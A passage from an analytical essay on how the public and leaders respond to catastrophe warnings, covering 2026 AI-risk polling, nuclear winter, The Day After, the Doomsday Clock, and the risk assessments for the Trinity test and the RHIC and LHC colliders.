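Americans have little confidence in the politicians and company leaders who would have to act. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May 2026, and two-thirds doubted that the federal government would enact policies to ensure AI is used appropriately, according to Elektrine's *CBS News poll finds most doubt government will ensure AI used appropriately* (2026). Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, and Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes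 Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver worried about losing work to self-driving trucks: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### Belief without action

Few people appear to act on their fears about AI, though reliable counts of protesters, donors and people who have written to legislators are scarce. Fortune's article shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety, whereas the polls might lead one to expect a mass movement.

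The best-supported explanation is low salience, meaning that people believe in the danger but think about other problems first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI.

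By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected it. Among everyone else, about 5% named AI. People who believed that AI will probably end humanity were thus barely more likely to call it a top issue. "Don't care" is too strong, since a voter who didn't name AI could still rank it third. Attention to AI may also be growing. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, but found that its importance had grown more over the past year than that of any other issue.

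Having no way to act probably matters too. A voter who trusts neither party on AI has no obvious candidate to support. Fortune notes that AI data centers have become prominent in major election races. Opponents of a data center have a specific building to object to, and there are officials who can refuse permission for it.

Fatalism has the least support as a general explanation, because fatalists would have little reason to favor pauses and safety standards. Landymore describes the 17% who are "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity as fatalistic, but the question measured how likely they thought disaster was, not whether they thought anyone could prevent it. They are the people most likely to resemble the villagers in Malawi who took more risks because they thought they were doomed. To test this, a pollster would need to report how many of them support a pause. Rutgers University's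 *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, which does not suggest widespread resignation.

Low salience could partly reflect fatalism. The extended parallel process model predicts that people who feel helpless about a danger may stop thinking about it, and they would then not list it as an important issue. A poll could test this by asking people who expect a catastrophe whether any law would prevent it, then comparing how highly AI ranks among those who say yes and those who say no.

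### Officials and executives

No published experiment appears to have tested how warnings of AI catastrophe affect legislators, officials or AI executives, so their reactions have to be inferred from the public's, which are a poor guide. Executives at AI companies think about AI every day and can delay a model themselves, so if one believed in the danger and went ahead anyway, neither low salience nor lack of a way to act would explain it. Legislators are more like the public in one respect, because they have many other issues to deal with and voters rarely press them on this one.

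## Nuclear weapons: nuclear winter, The Day After and the Doomsday Clock

The history of the cold war may help show how heads of government respond to warnings of catastrophe, which experiments on ordinary people cannot. In late 1983, scientists announced that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet, and the television film *The Day After* showed a city in Kansas after a nuclear attack. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. If the warnings helped bring about that agreement, they are a hopeful precedent for warnings about AI.

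### Smoke and sunlight

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated that the bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire, but few scientists thought about smoke until the early 1980s. A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area that may merge into a firestorm, whose powerful updraft carries soot upward. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which makes it rise further. According to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), smoke in the lower atmosphere falls or washes out within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can last for years and spread around the world. The ground below gets darker, colder and drier, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

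The share of sunlight that passes straight through a layer of smoke is

e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, rises with the amount of soot overhead. With the sun directly above, an optical depth of 2 lets through about 14% of the direct light, and 4 lets through about 2%. Beyond that, more smoke makes little difference, because there is hardly any light left to block.

In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) adapted models of volcanic eruptions to estimate how nuclear war would affect the climate. The five scientists included the astronomer Carl Sagan, famous for his television series *Cosmos*. They simulated wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). In many of the simulations, smoke and dust encircled the earth within two weeks, average light fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures reached −15°C to −25°C. They also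 calculated that 100 megatons, a tiny part of the superpowers' arsenals, might be enough to cause similar effects if it fell on city centers. Their model was crude and left out winds, seasons and the oceans, which would have warmed the land.

### Winter or autumn

The fiercest critics worked at Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The historian Andrew Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Edward Teller, a physicist there, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller thought the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know whether a war would cool the climate. Yet the National Security Archive (2024) has published an internal Livermore study from 1983 whose results were similar to those of Sagan's group. The study estimated that a full-scale war would cut sunlight in the northern hemisphere by 90% or more and could cool the continents by up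 to 30°C.

Three-dimensional climate models soon gave milder results. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the effects would be closer to a nuclear autumn, because heat from the oceans would limit the cooling and rain would remove some of the smoke. They still thought crop failures could starve people far from the fighting. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 reappraisal by Turco, Toon and colleagues, replied that the many corrections to their theory had largely canceled out. It added that a war would severely damage the ozone layer.

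In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke turned the sky black at noon and cooled the Persian Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not disrupt Asia's harvests. Sagan later admitted the mistake. The episode showed that soot does not always rise as high as he had feared. It is weaker evidence about burning cities, because the wells were separate fires scattered across a desert, and a firestorm would drive smoke upward much harder. By contrast, Ingram (2023) notes in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose as high as 23 kilometers and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months.

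University scientists returned to the subject in 2007 and found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the planet enough to harm agriculture. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, concluded that such a war would probably not have these global effects. A 2022 paper estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. Ross attributes the disagreement between university and laboratory scientists largely to their employers, since weapons laboratories gain from spending on weapons. That may explain why each group finds its own assumptions natural, but it doesn't show which assumptions are right.

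Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence. Their 2025 report proposes four scenarios for future models, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warheads, but does not estimate the effects of any of them. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, while the report considers it more likely that they would fire about half. The biggest physical uncertainties are how cities would burn and what the fires would emit. Errors at each step multiply, so a best estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere could be as low as 0.6 million or as high as 40 million if scientists knew only to within a factor of two how much of a city would burn, how much of the burning material would become soot, and how much of the soot would reach the stratosphere. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

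### Different policies from one finding

Sagan (1983) thought the inescapable policy implication of nuclear winter was that the superpowers should cut their arsenals as fast as possible to a level that could not cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that level at a small percentage of the existing total.

Caspar Weinberger, the US secretary of defense, saw no need to change nuclear strategy. His report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), discussed the finding in relation to new weapons, arms reductions and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study* describes the hearing that followed. The Pentagon accepted that a nuclear war might cause a global deep freeze but refused to rethink its strategy. Sagan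 complained that the Pentagon had used the science to justify its existing policies, and said the report would earn a D as a student paper.

Supporters of missile defense could argue that warheads destroyed in flight would start no fires. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* covers a study for the Pentagon that agreed this was possible but warned that a defended country might retaliate massively, making nuclear winter more likely. Others, such as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, favored more accurate weapons. The distance at which a blast can destroy a hardened target grows with the cube root of the weapon's yield, so a missile that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield and would start fewer fires.

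The nuclear winter finding raised the estimated loss from a war (*L* in the earlier formula for when a precaution pays). A larger loss makes every measure that lowers the probability of war more valuable in the same proportion, so the finding could not settle whether disarmament or missile defense was the better way to prevent one. It strengthened the case for missile defense among people who thought it would deter an attack, and the case against it among those who thought it would provoke one. The finding favored policies that would reduce the smoke from a war, but these could be dangerous too. If both sides knew how many explosions would cause a nuclear winter, one might attack with slightly fewer and expect no reply, because retaliation would cause a winter that harmed both.

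### A minute of information

Ingram tested whether learning about nuclear winter makes people more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The January 2023 study had 3,000 participants, 1,500 each in Britain and the United States. Half of the participants first answered questions about nuclear winter and spent a minute looking at two graphics showing the 2022 paper's estimates of starvation. All of them then read a fictional news story in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and rated possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

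| | Supported a nuclear strike, not informed | Supported a nuclear strike, informed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 | 131 of 750 |
| Britain | 157 of 750 | 135 of 750 |
| Both | 21.0% | 17.7% |

Ingram describes the results as statistically significant, but a standard two-sided test gives *p*-values of about 0.08 for the United States and 0.15 for Britain. The two countries combined show a significant fall of 3.3 percentage points (*p* about 0.02, 95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.1). The headline finding, that support was a third lower with the information among people who voted for the governing parties, is less reliable. Among American Democrats, there were 96 supporters without the information and 66 with it. Among all other Americans, the numbers were 62 and 65.

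The effect is small, but it is toward caution, even though participants learned that scientists disagree about the scale of the danger. Participants also had an obvious way to reduce the danger, since refusing to retaliate takes no effort and removes one cause of the fires.

### *The Day After*

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. The film follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, while a later thesis by Powell gives 100 million. Powell adds that Americans' fear of nuclear war had already peaked in 1982.

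Many people expected *The Day After* to turn viewers against the arms race. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, cites more than a dozen reports on the film, none of which found a measurable effect on viewers' opinions about nuclear policy. The film also didn't change how likely they thought a war was, or whether they felt able to influence the outcome, but it did change how they pictured a war. Feldman and Sigelman (1985) found that people became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Less educated viewers in particular became more worried.

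Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. According to Fiske's summary of their early results, people thought about nuclear war more often, felt more hopeless about it and were less eager to survive one, whether or not they had watched the film. The publicity apparently mattered as much as the film, so comparing viewers with nonviewers would miss much of the effect. Comparing the same people before and after the broadcast would also include the effects of other news. The extra attention faded within weeks.

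A study of 63 students did not support Steyaert's (1985) prediction that *The Day After* would make viewers less willing to work against nuclear war by frightening them without offering a remedy. The dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* reports an experiment in which fear made women more active on the issue and men less active, though this result would need confirmation before anyone relied on it.

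Reagan watched The Day After at Camp David on October 10, before it aired, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He added that his own reaction was to do everything possible "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He had held both views for years, although people often cite his remark about being depressed as proof that the film changed history.

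Still, the surveys cannot rule out that the film influenced policy through the president. A message's effect on a decision depends on how much it changes each person's views and how much influence each person has. Suppose the president has 40% of the influence over an arms decision and the public as a whole has 20%. If the film raises the president's willingness to negotiate by 10 points on some scale, the decision moves by 4 points. To have the same effect through the public, the film would have to raise the public's average by 20 points. A random survey of a thousand Americans would almost certainly not include the president, and if it did, his change of view would barely affect the average.

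### Why most people did nothing

In the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. Most Americans expected to die if it happened, and 77% wanted both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. But Fiske found that most people never wrote a letter, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign.

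The psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw studied the exceptions in 1983. They compared the public with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who build shelters and store food. The table combines their results with related findings that Fiske describes.

| | Most people | Activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is nuclear war likely? | Fairly unlikely in the next ten years | More likely than the public thinks | Relatively likely |
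| Can citizens help prevent it? | No | Yes | No |
| Could they survive it? | No | No | Yes |
| How much do they worry? | Little | More than the public | Little |

Activists and survivalists both tended to rate war as likely. Activists tried to prevent it because they thought they could. Survivalists were fatalistic about prevention, but they prepared for war because they thought preparation would save them. An AI researcher who thinks a catastrophe is unavoidable might similarly stop working to prevent it and start looking for a safe place to live. The comparison cannot show that believing they could make a difference made people active, though, because people may also come to believe in a cause after they join it.

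*People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987) concludes that people who are active on the issue differ from others mainly in their sense of political efficacy and in how often they think about it. In the earlier review, Fiske argues that inaction is not irrational if people are right that they can't make a difference. The argument is strongest for people who care only about themselves. Suppose a year of campaigning lowers the probability of a war that would kill everyone in the United States by one in a billion. If people value their own lives at $10 million, the benefit is worth one cent to the campaigner and about $2.3 million to all 234 million Americans of the time.

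*Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, offers a different explanation. Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti thought most people were suppressing a terror too great to bear, which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called "psychic numbing", and that more frightening speeches would only numb them further. They advised campaigners to offer anger, love, hope and something to do. Fiske doubted that most people felt this terror. The evidence for it came mostly from therapists' interviews with unusual patients, and researchers who worry about nuclear war may assume that everyone else does too. Sandman and Valenti conceded that hardly anyone had tested frightening messages on people who were already terrified. Fiske nevertheless gives similar advice, recommending that every frightening message be paired with an action that ordinary people can take and believe will work.

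Fatalism took several forms among people who did nothing to prevent a war. One study that Fiske cites identified "hedonists", who thought they should enjoy themselves now because war might come, and "altruistic fatalists", who thought that nobody could prevent a war but that they should do good in the meantime.

### The Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and in 1947 it put a clock on its cover to represent how close humanity was to destroying itself. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set it to seven minutes to midnight because the hands looked good there. According to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), its Science and Security Board now sets the clock each year after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. The board relies on its judgment of recent events, without a formula.

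The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. It did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over before the Bulletin could respond. In 1991 it went back to 17 minutes, its furthest from midnight. The Bulletin's board later began to consider other dangers, such as climate change and AI, and to count in seconds. On January 27, 2026, it moved the clock forward four seconds, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons.

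The clock shows whether the board thinks the danger is rising or falling, but it does not give a probability. It was 12 times as far from midnight in 1991 as it is now, but the board does not claim that the risk has risen twelvefold. The board has never said what probability a minute represents, over what period, or how many deaths would count as midnight, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the clock or show that any setting was wrong. The clock is useful for getting attention but not for deciding how much to spend on a precaution.

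In 1986, the economist Joel Slemrod used the Doomsday Clock as a measure of how threatening the world seemed and found that Americans tended to save less when it was closer to midnight, as people would if they doubted they would live to spend the money. But the clock had moved only about a dozen times, and many other things affect saving. Slemrod also treated the clock as an indicator of fear, so his study cannot show whether moving the hands changes what people do. An experiment could test that by showing the latest setting to some people and withholding it from others.

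### Reagan, Gorbachev and the treaties

The warnings came in the middle of a longer sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes that both sides give up land-based intermediate-range missiles |
| April 1982 | Reagan says a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces the missile defense plan |
| October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After*; Sagan's group announces its findings |
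| November 1983 | NATO's Able Archer exercise alarms the Soviet Union; ABC broadcasts the film; Soviet negotiators walk out of the missile talks |
| January 1984 | Reagan calls for dialogue in a conciliatory speech |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons but fail to agree about missile defense |
| December 1987 | They sign a treaty that bans intermediate-range missiles |
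| July 1991 | Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush sign a treaty to cut long-range weapons |

Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) argues that only the events of late 1983, including the film, reversed Reagan's rhetoric and policy. His tone did soften in January 1984, but he had proposed the central idea of the 1987 treaty two years before he saw the film, and had already said that nobody could win a nuclear war. The film is no more likely to have caused the change in tone than Able Archer or a Pentagon briefing that autumn on American war plans, which Reagan described in his diary as "a most sobering experience".

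Reagan took the possibility of nuclear winter seriously. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2022) include his statement that it was "theoretically possible". In February 1985, he told The New York Times that scientists believed a nuclear war could have no victor "because we would wipe out the earth as we know it". He compared the effect to volcanic eruptions that had brought snow in July. His administration kept building weapons and pursuing missile defense, so the nuclear winter finding evidently did not change his main policies.

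The evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev is somewhat stronger. In a 2000 interview, he said that learning about it from Russian and American models had been "a great stimulus" to act. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him, had helped to publicize the Soviet research. Ross says that Gorbachev took the danger far more seriously than Reagan's administration did. But Gorbachev was speaking some 15 years later, when he had reason to present his motives as noble. In the 1980s he also needed to cut military spending to reform the economy, and he often described the 1986 Chernobyl accident as a turning point in his thinking.

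The terms of the treaties are also evidence against nuclear winter as their main cause, because leaders who mainly wanted to prevent one would have wanted much deeper cuts. The 1987 agreement removed less than 5% of the world's nuclear warheads, and the 1991 agreement allowed each side about 6,000 long-range ones. Both left far more than the small percentage of the arsenals that Sagan considered safe.

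Public opinion does not explain the timing either. Most Americans already wanted a mutual freeze before 1983, and *The Day After* did not measurably increase support for one. Both warnings were public for more than a year before Gorbachev took power, and the superpowers signed no major arms agreement in that time. The warnings may have strengthened the resolve of two leaders who already wanted to reduce the danger, but each leader also needed a counterpart who would agree to a treaty.

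## Risk assessments made before going ahead, from Trinity to particle colliders

Reagan and Gorbachev learned about nuclear winter decades after their countries had built the weapons that could cause it. On a few occasions, though, scientists have asked before an experiment whether it could destroy the world. The best-known of these go-ahead risk assessments concern the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, and two particle colliders. Each time, the scientists found practically no danger and the experiment went ahead.

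### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build nuclear weapons. Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion would release energy, which could heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan.

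In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, another member of the group. Bethe said that he had checked the idea immediately and found it "incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. In August 1946, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602.

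Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the argument in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at very high speed. Nobody had measured how often they would fuse, so the report deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that fast nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electron volts, the yield of the most dangerous likely reaction. The air loses heat when hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes.

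Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production and called the result the safety factor. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, so any burning would die out. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, while a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic meters. Even then, collisions between light and electrons would drain more energy. The three physicists still recommended further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

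LA-602 came 13 months after the Trinity test of July 16, 1945. Before the test, the scientists had Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's wartime calculations, but no measurements of nitrogen fusion. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction in the 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

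How confident people felt depended partly on how well they knew the calculations. Bethe said the danger of igniting the atmosphere never crossed his mind during the test, and that he was worried the bomb would fail to go off. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would burn. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the bomb project from Washington, was stunned by the length of the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

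Bethe's public statements grew firmer. Time reports that he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By 1976 he was calling ignition "simply impossible". The year before, Livermore National Laboratory had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, using fusion rates far above the measured ones. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reports that the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Bethe's descriptions were reasonable given the evidence, both in the 1940s and 30 years later.

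### Three in a million

Many accounts say that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Compton supposedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

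The evidence for this limit is poor. Buck wrote 14 years after the test and had no scientific training. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of the quotations in her article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations. The surviving argument also gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability, so it could not have produced a chance slightly below three in a million.

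Later writers have misquoted the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and a 2025 paper on AI gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times Horgan's figure.

Compton may still have had some limit in mind. In his memoir he flatly rejected the replacement argument, writing that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But a limit of three in a million is less strict than it sounds. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it would allow an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, even ignoring future generations.

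### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York state, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, started up in 2008. Critics feared these colliders could cause three kinds of disaster.

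One involved strange matter, which would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. It might be more stable than ordinary matter, in which case a small lump of it, a strangelet, could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might grow until it had consumed the earth, while a positively charged one would repel them and do no harm. A disaster therefore requires that strangelets exist, last long enough and have a negative charge, and that the collider can make them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a contemporary summary that called it "exceedingly unlikely" that the collider could make strangelets and said that theory strongly favored a positive charge. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), earlier searches at Brookhaven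 and CERN had found no strangelets.

Another fear was that a collision would create a tiny black hole. Gravity is normally far too weak for this, but in some theories with extra dimensions it is much stronger at very short distances. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate immediately by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. If it did not evaporate, it might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow the planet.

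The third possibility was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could create a bubble of the lower state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### The evidence from cosmic rays

In 1999, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in a magazine that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he thought a disaster was not plausible. The press picked up the story. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" the three disasters it considered, and that there was no reason to delay the collider.

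Part of the case for safety rested on cosmic rays, natural particles that strike the earth, the moon and the stars, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were catastrophic, these bodies should have been destroyed long ago. The comparison is fairly direct for vacuum decay, because the bubble would spread no matter where the collision occurred.

The cosmic-ray argument is less direct for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the moon, the products fly off at great speed and may have little chance to interact. A collider smashes two beams head-on, so the products can be almost at rest. In 1999, Arnon Dar and his colleagues addressed this difference by considering cosmic rays that hit one another in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced, and new stars would absorb them as they formed. If the strangelets were dangerous, they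 would make those stars explode, and astronomers know roughly how often stars explode. Dar and his colleagues concluded that the probability of a disaster was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out possible gaps in these arguments. If strangelets had certain unfortunate properties, the survival of the moon and stars would not show that the collider was safe. Kent accepted that this did not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist. He also noted that the four physicists had revised their review after criticism and now disclaimed any attempt to say what level of risk was acceptable.

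Even if Dar's limit was sound, it was less reassuring than it looked. A risk of two in a billion per year is two in 100 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, that is 120 expected deaths. This is an upper bound, and the true figure could be zero. But few people would let a laboratory run an experiment if it could show only that the expected death toll was no more than 120. In a 2004 paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent argued that to match the standards for radiation hazards, the risk should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, two million times lower than Dar's limit. He wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help set an acceptable limit well before anyone ran it.

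In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so even if such disasters were common, all surviving observers would live on planets that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by considering when the earth formed. If disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster was likely to have happened, but the earth formed fairly late. They concluded, five years after RHIC started running, that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

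Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote the main study of black holes at the LHC in 2008. Their argument has three layers, and each matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay almost immediately.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then make charged black holes too, and these would stop inside the earth, which has survived.
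3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the earth than it will last anyway, or would quickly destroy dense stars called white dwarfs and neutron stars. Astronomers see many such stars that are very old.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that the black holes posed no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety group, which included Mangano, relied on this work and reached the same conclusion.

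### Correcting for flawed arguments

A study may put the probability of disaster at one in a billion and still leave readers with good reason to believe a higher figure, because the study could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

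A safety study estimates only P(*X* | *A*), the risk of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster if it is wrong is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

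| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 20% | 10.01% |
| 99% | 20% | 10% | 81.2% |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) attributes the figure in the second row to a talk Mangano gave about black holes at the LHC. Once the chance of error is included, that figure is no more reassuring than one in a billion. The last row shows that the correction can also lower an estimate, so it applies to confident predictions of doom as well as confident assurances of safety.

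The chance of error may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Dar's argument had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

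Mistakes can occur in the arithmetic, in the model of a particular situation, or in the underlying theory. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was at fault, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the earth.

In the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954, a faulty model led Los Alamos designers to underestimate the power of a hydrogen bomb. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but it was 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it supplied more energy than the other form. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

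Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, takes the Bravo error as a reason to distrust the ignition calculations, since the same laboratory made it with more time and better knowledge. Bravo's designers had overlooked a reaction, and the ignition argument would most likely have failed in the same way. But an error of the same size would not have set the air on fire, because Bravo was about three times as powerful as expected, while the air around a bomb is tens of thousands of times too cool for the fire to come close to sustaining itself.

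The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues illustrated this with the LHC. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the collider, and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low figure without a separate argument, and said that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment of the collider's safety.

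However, a flawed safety argument can still reach a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the gap they had found in the argument that RHIC was safe, the upper limit on the risk fell. A disaster at the LHC would also have required several unlikely things to be true at once, and a mistake in the safety report would not make them true. A figure far below 0.15% therefore seems defensible, though nobody can say exactly how far below.

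Another objection is that the correction would forbid almost any action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, a stated risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

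The best remedy is to have independent arguments for the same conclusion, because the conclusion then loses its support only if all of them fail. Giddings and Mangano's three layers are close to independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to show the experiment is dangerous and trades criticisms with the team making the assessment.

### Who could have stopped the experiments

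| | Who assessed the risk | Who decided to go ahead | Limit on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | The project's own physicists, in secret | Leaders of the bomb project | Three in a million, if Buck's story is true |
| RHIC | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory's director | The laboratory | None |
| LHC | CERN physicists and outside colleagues | CERN | None |

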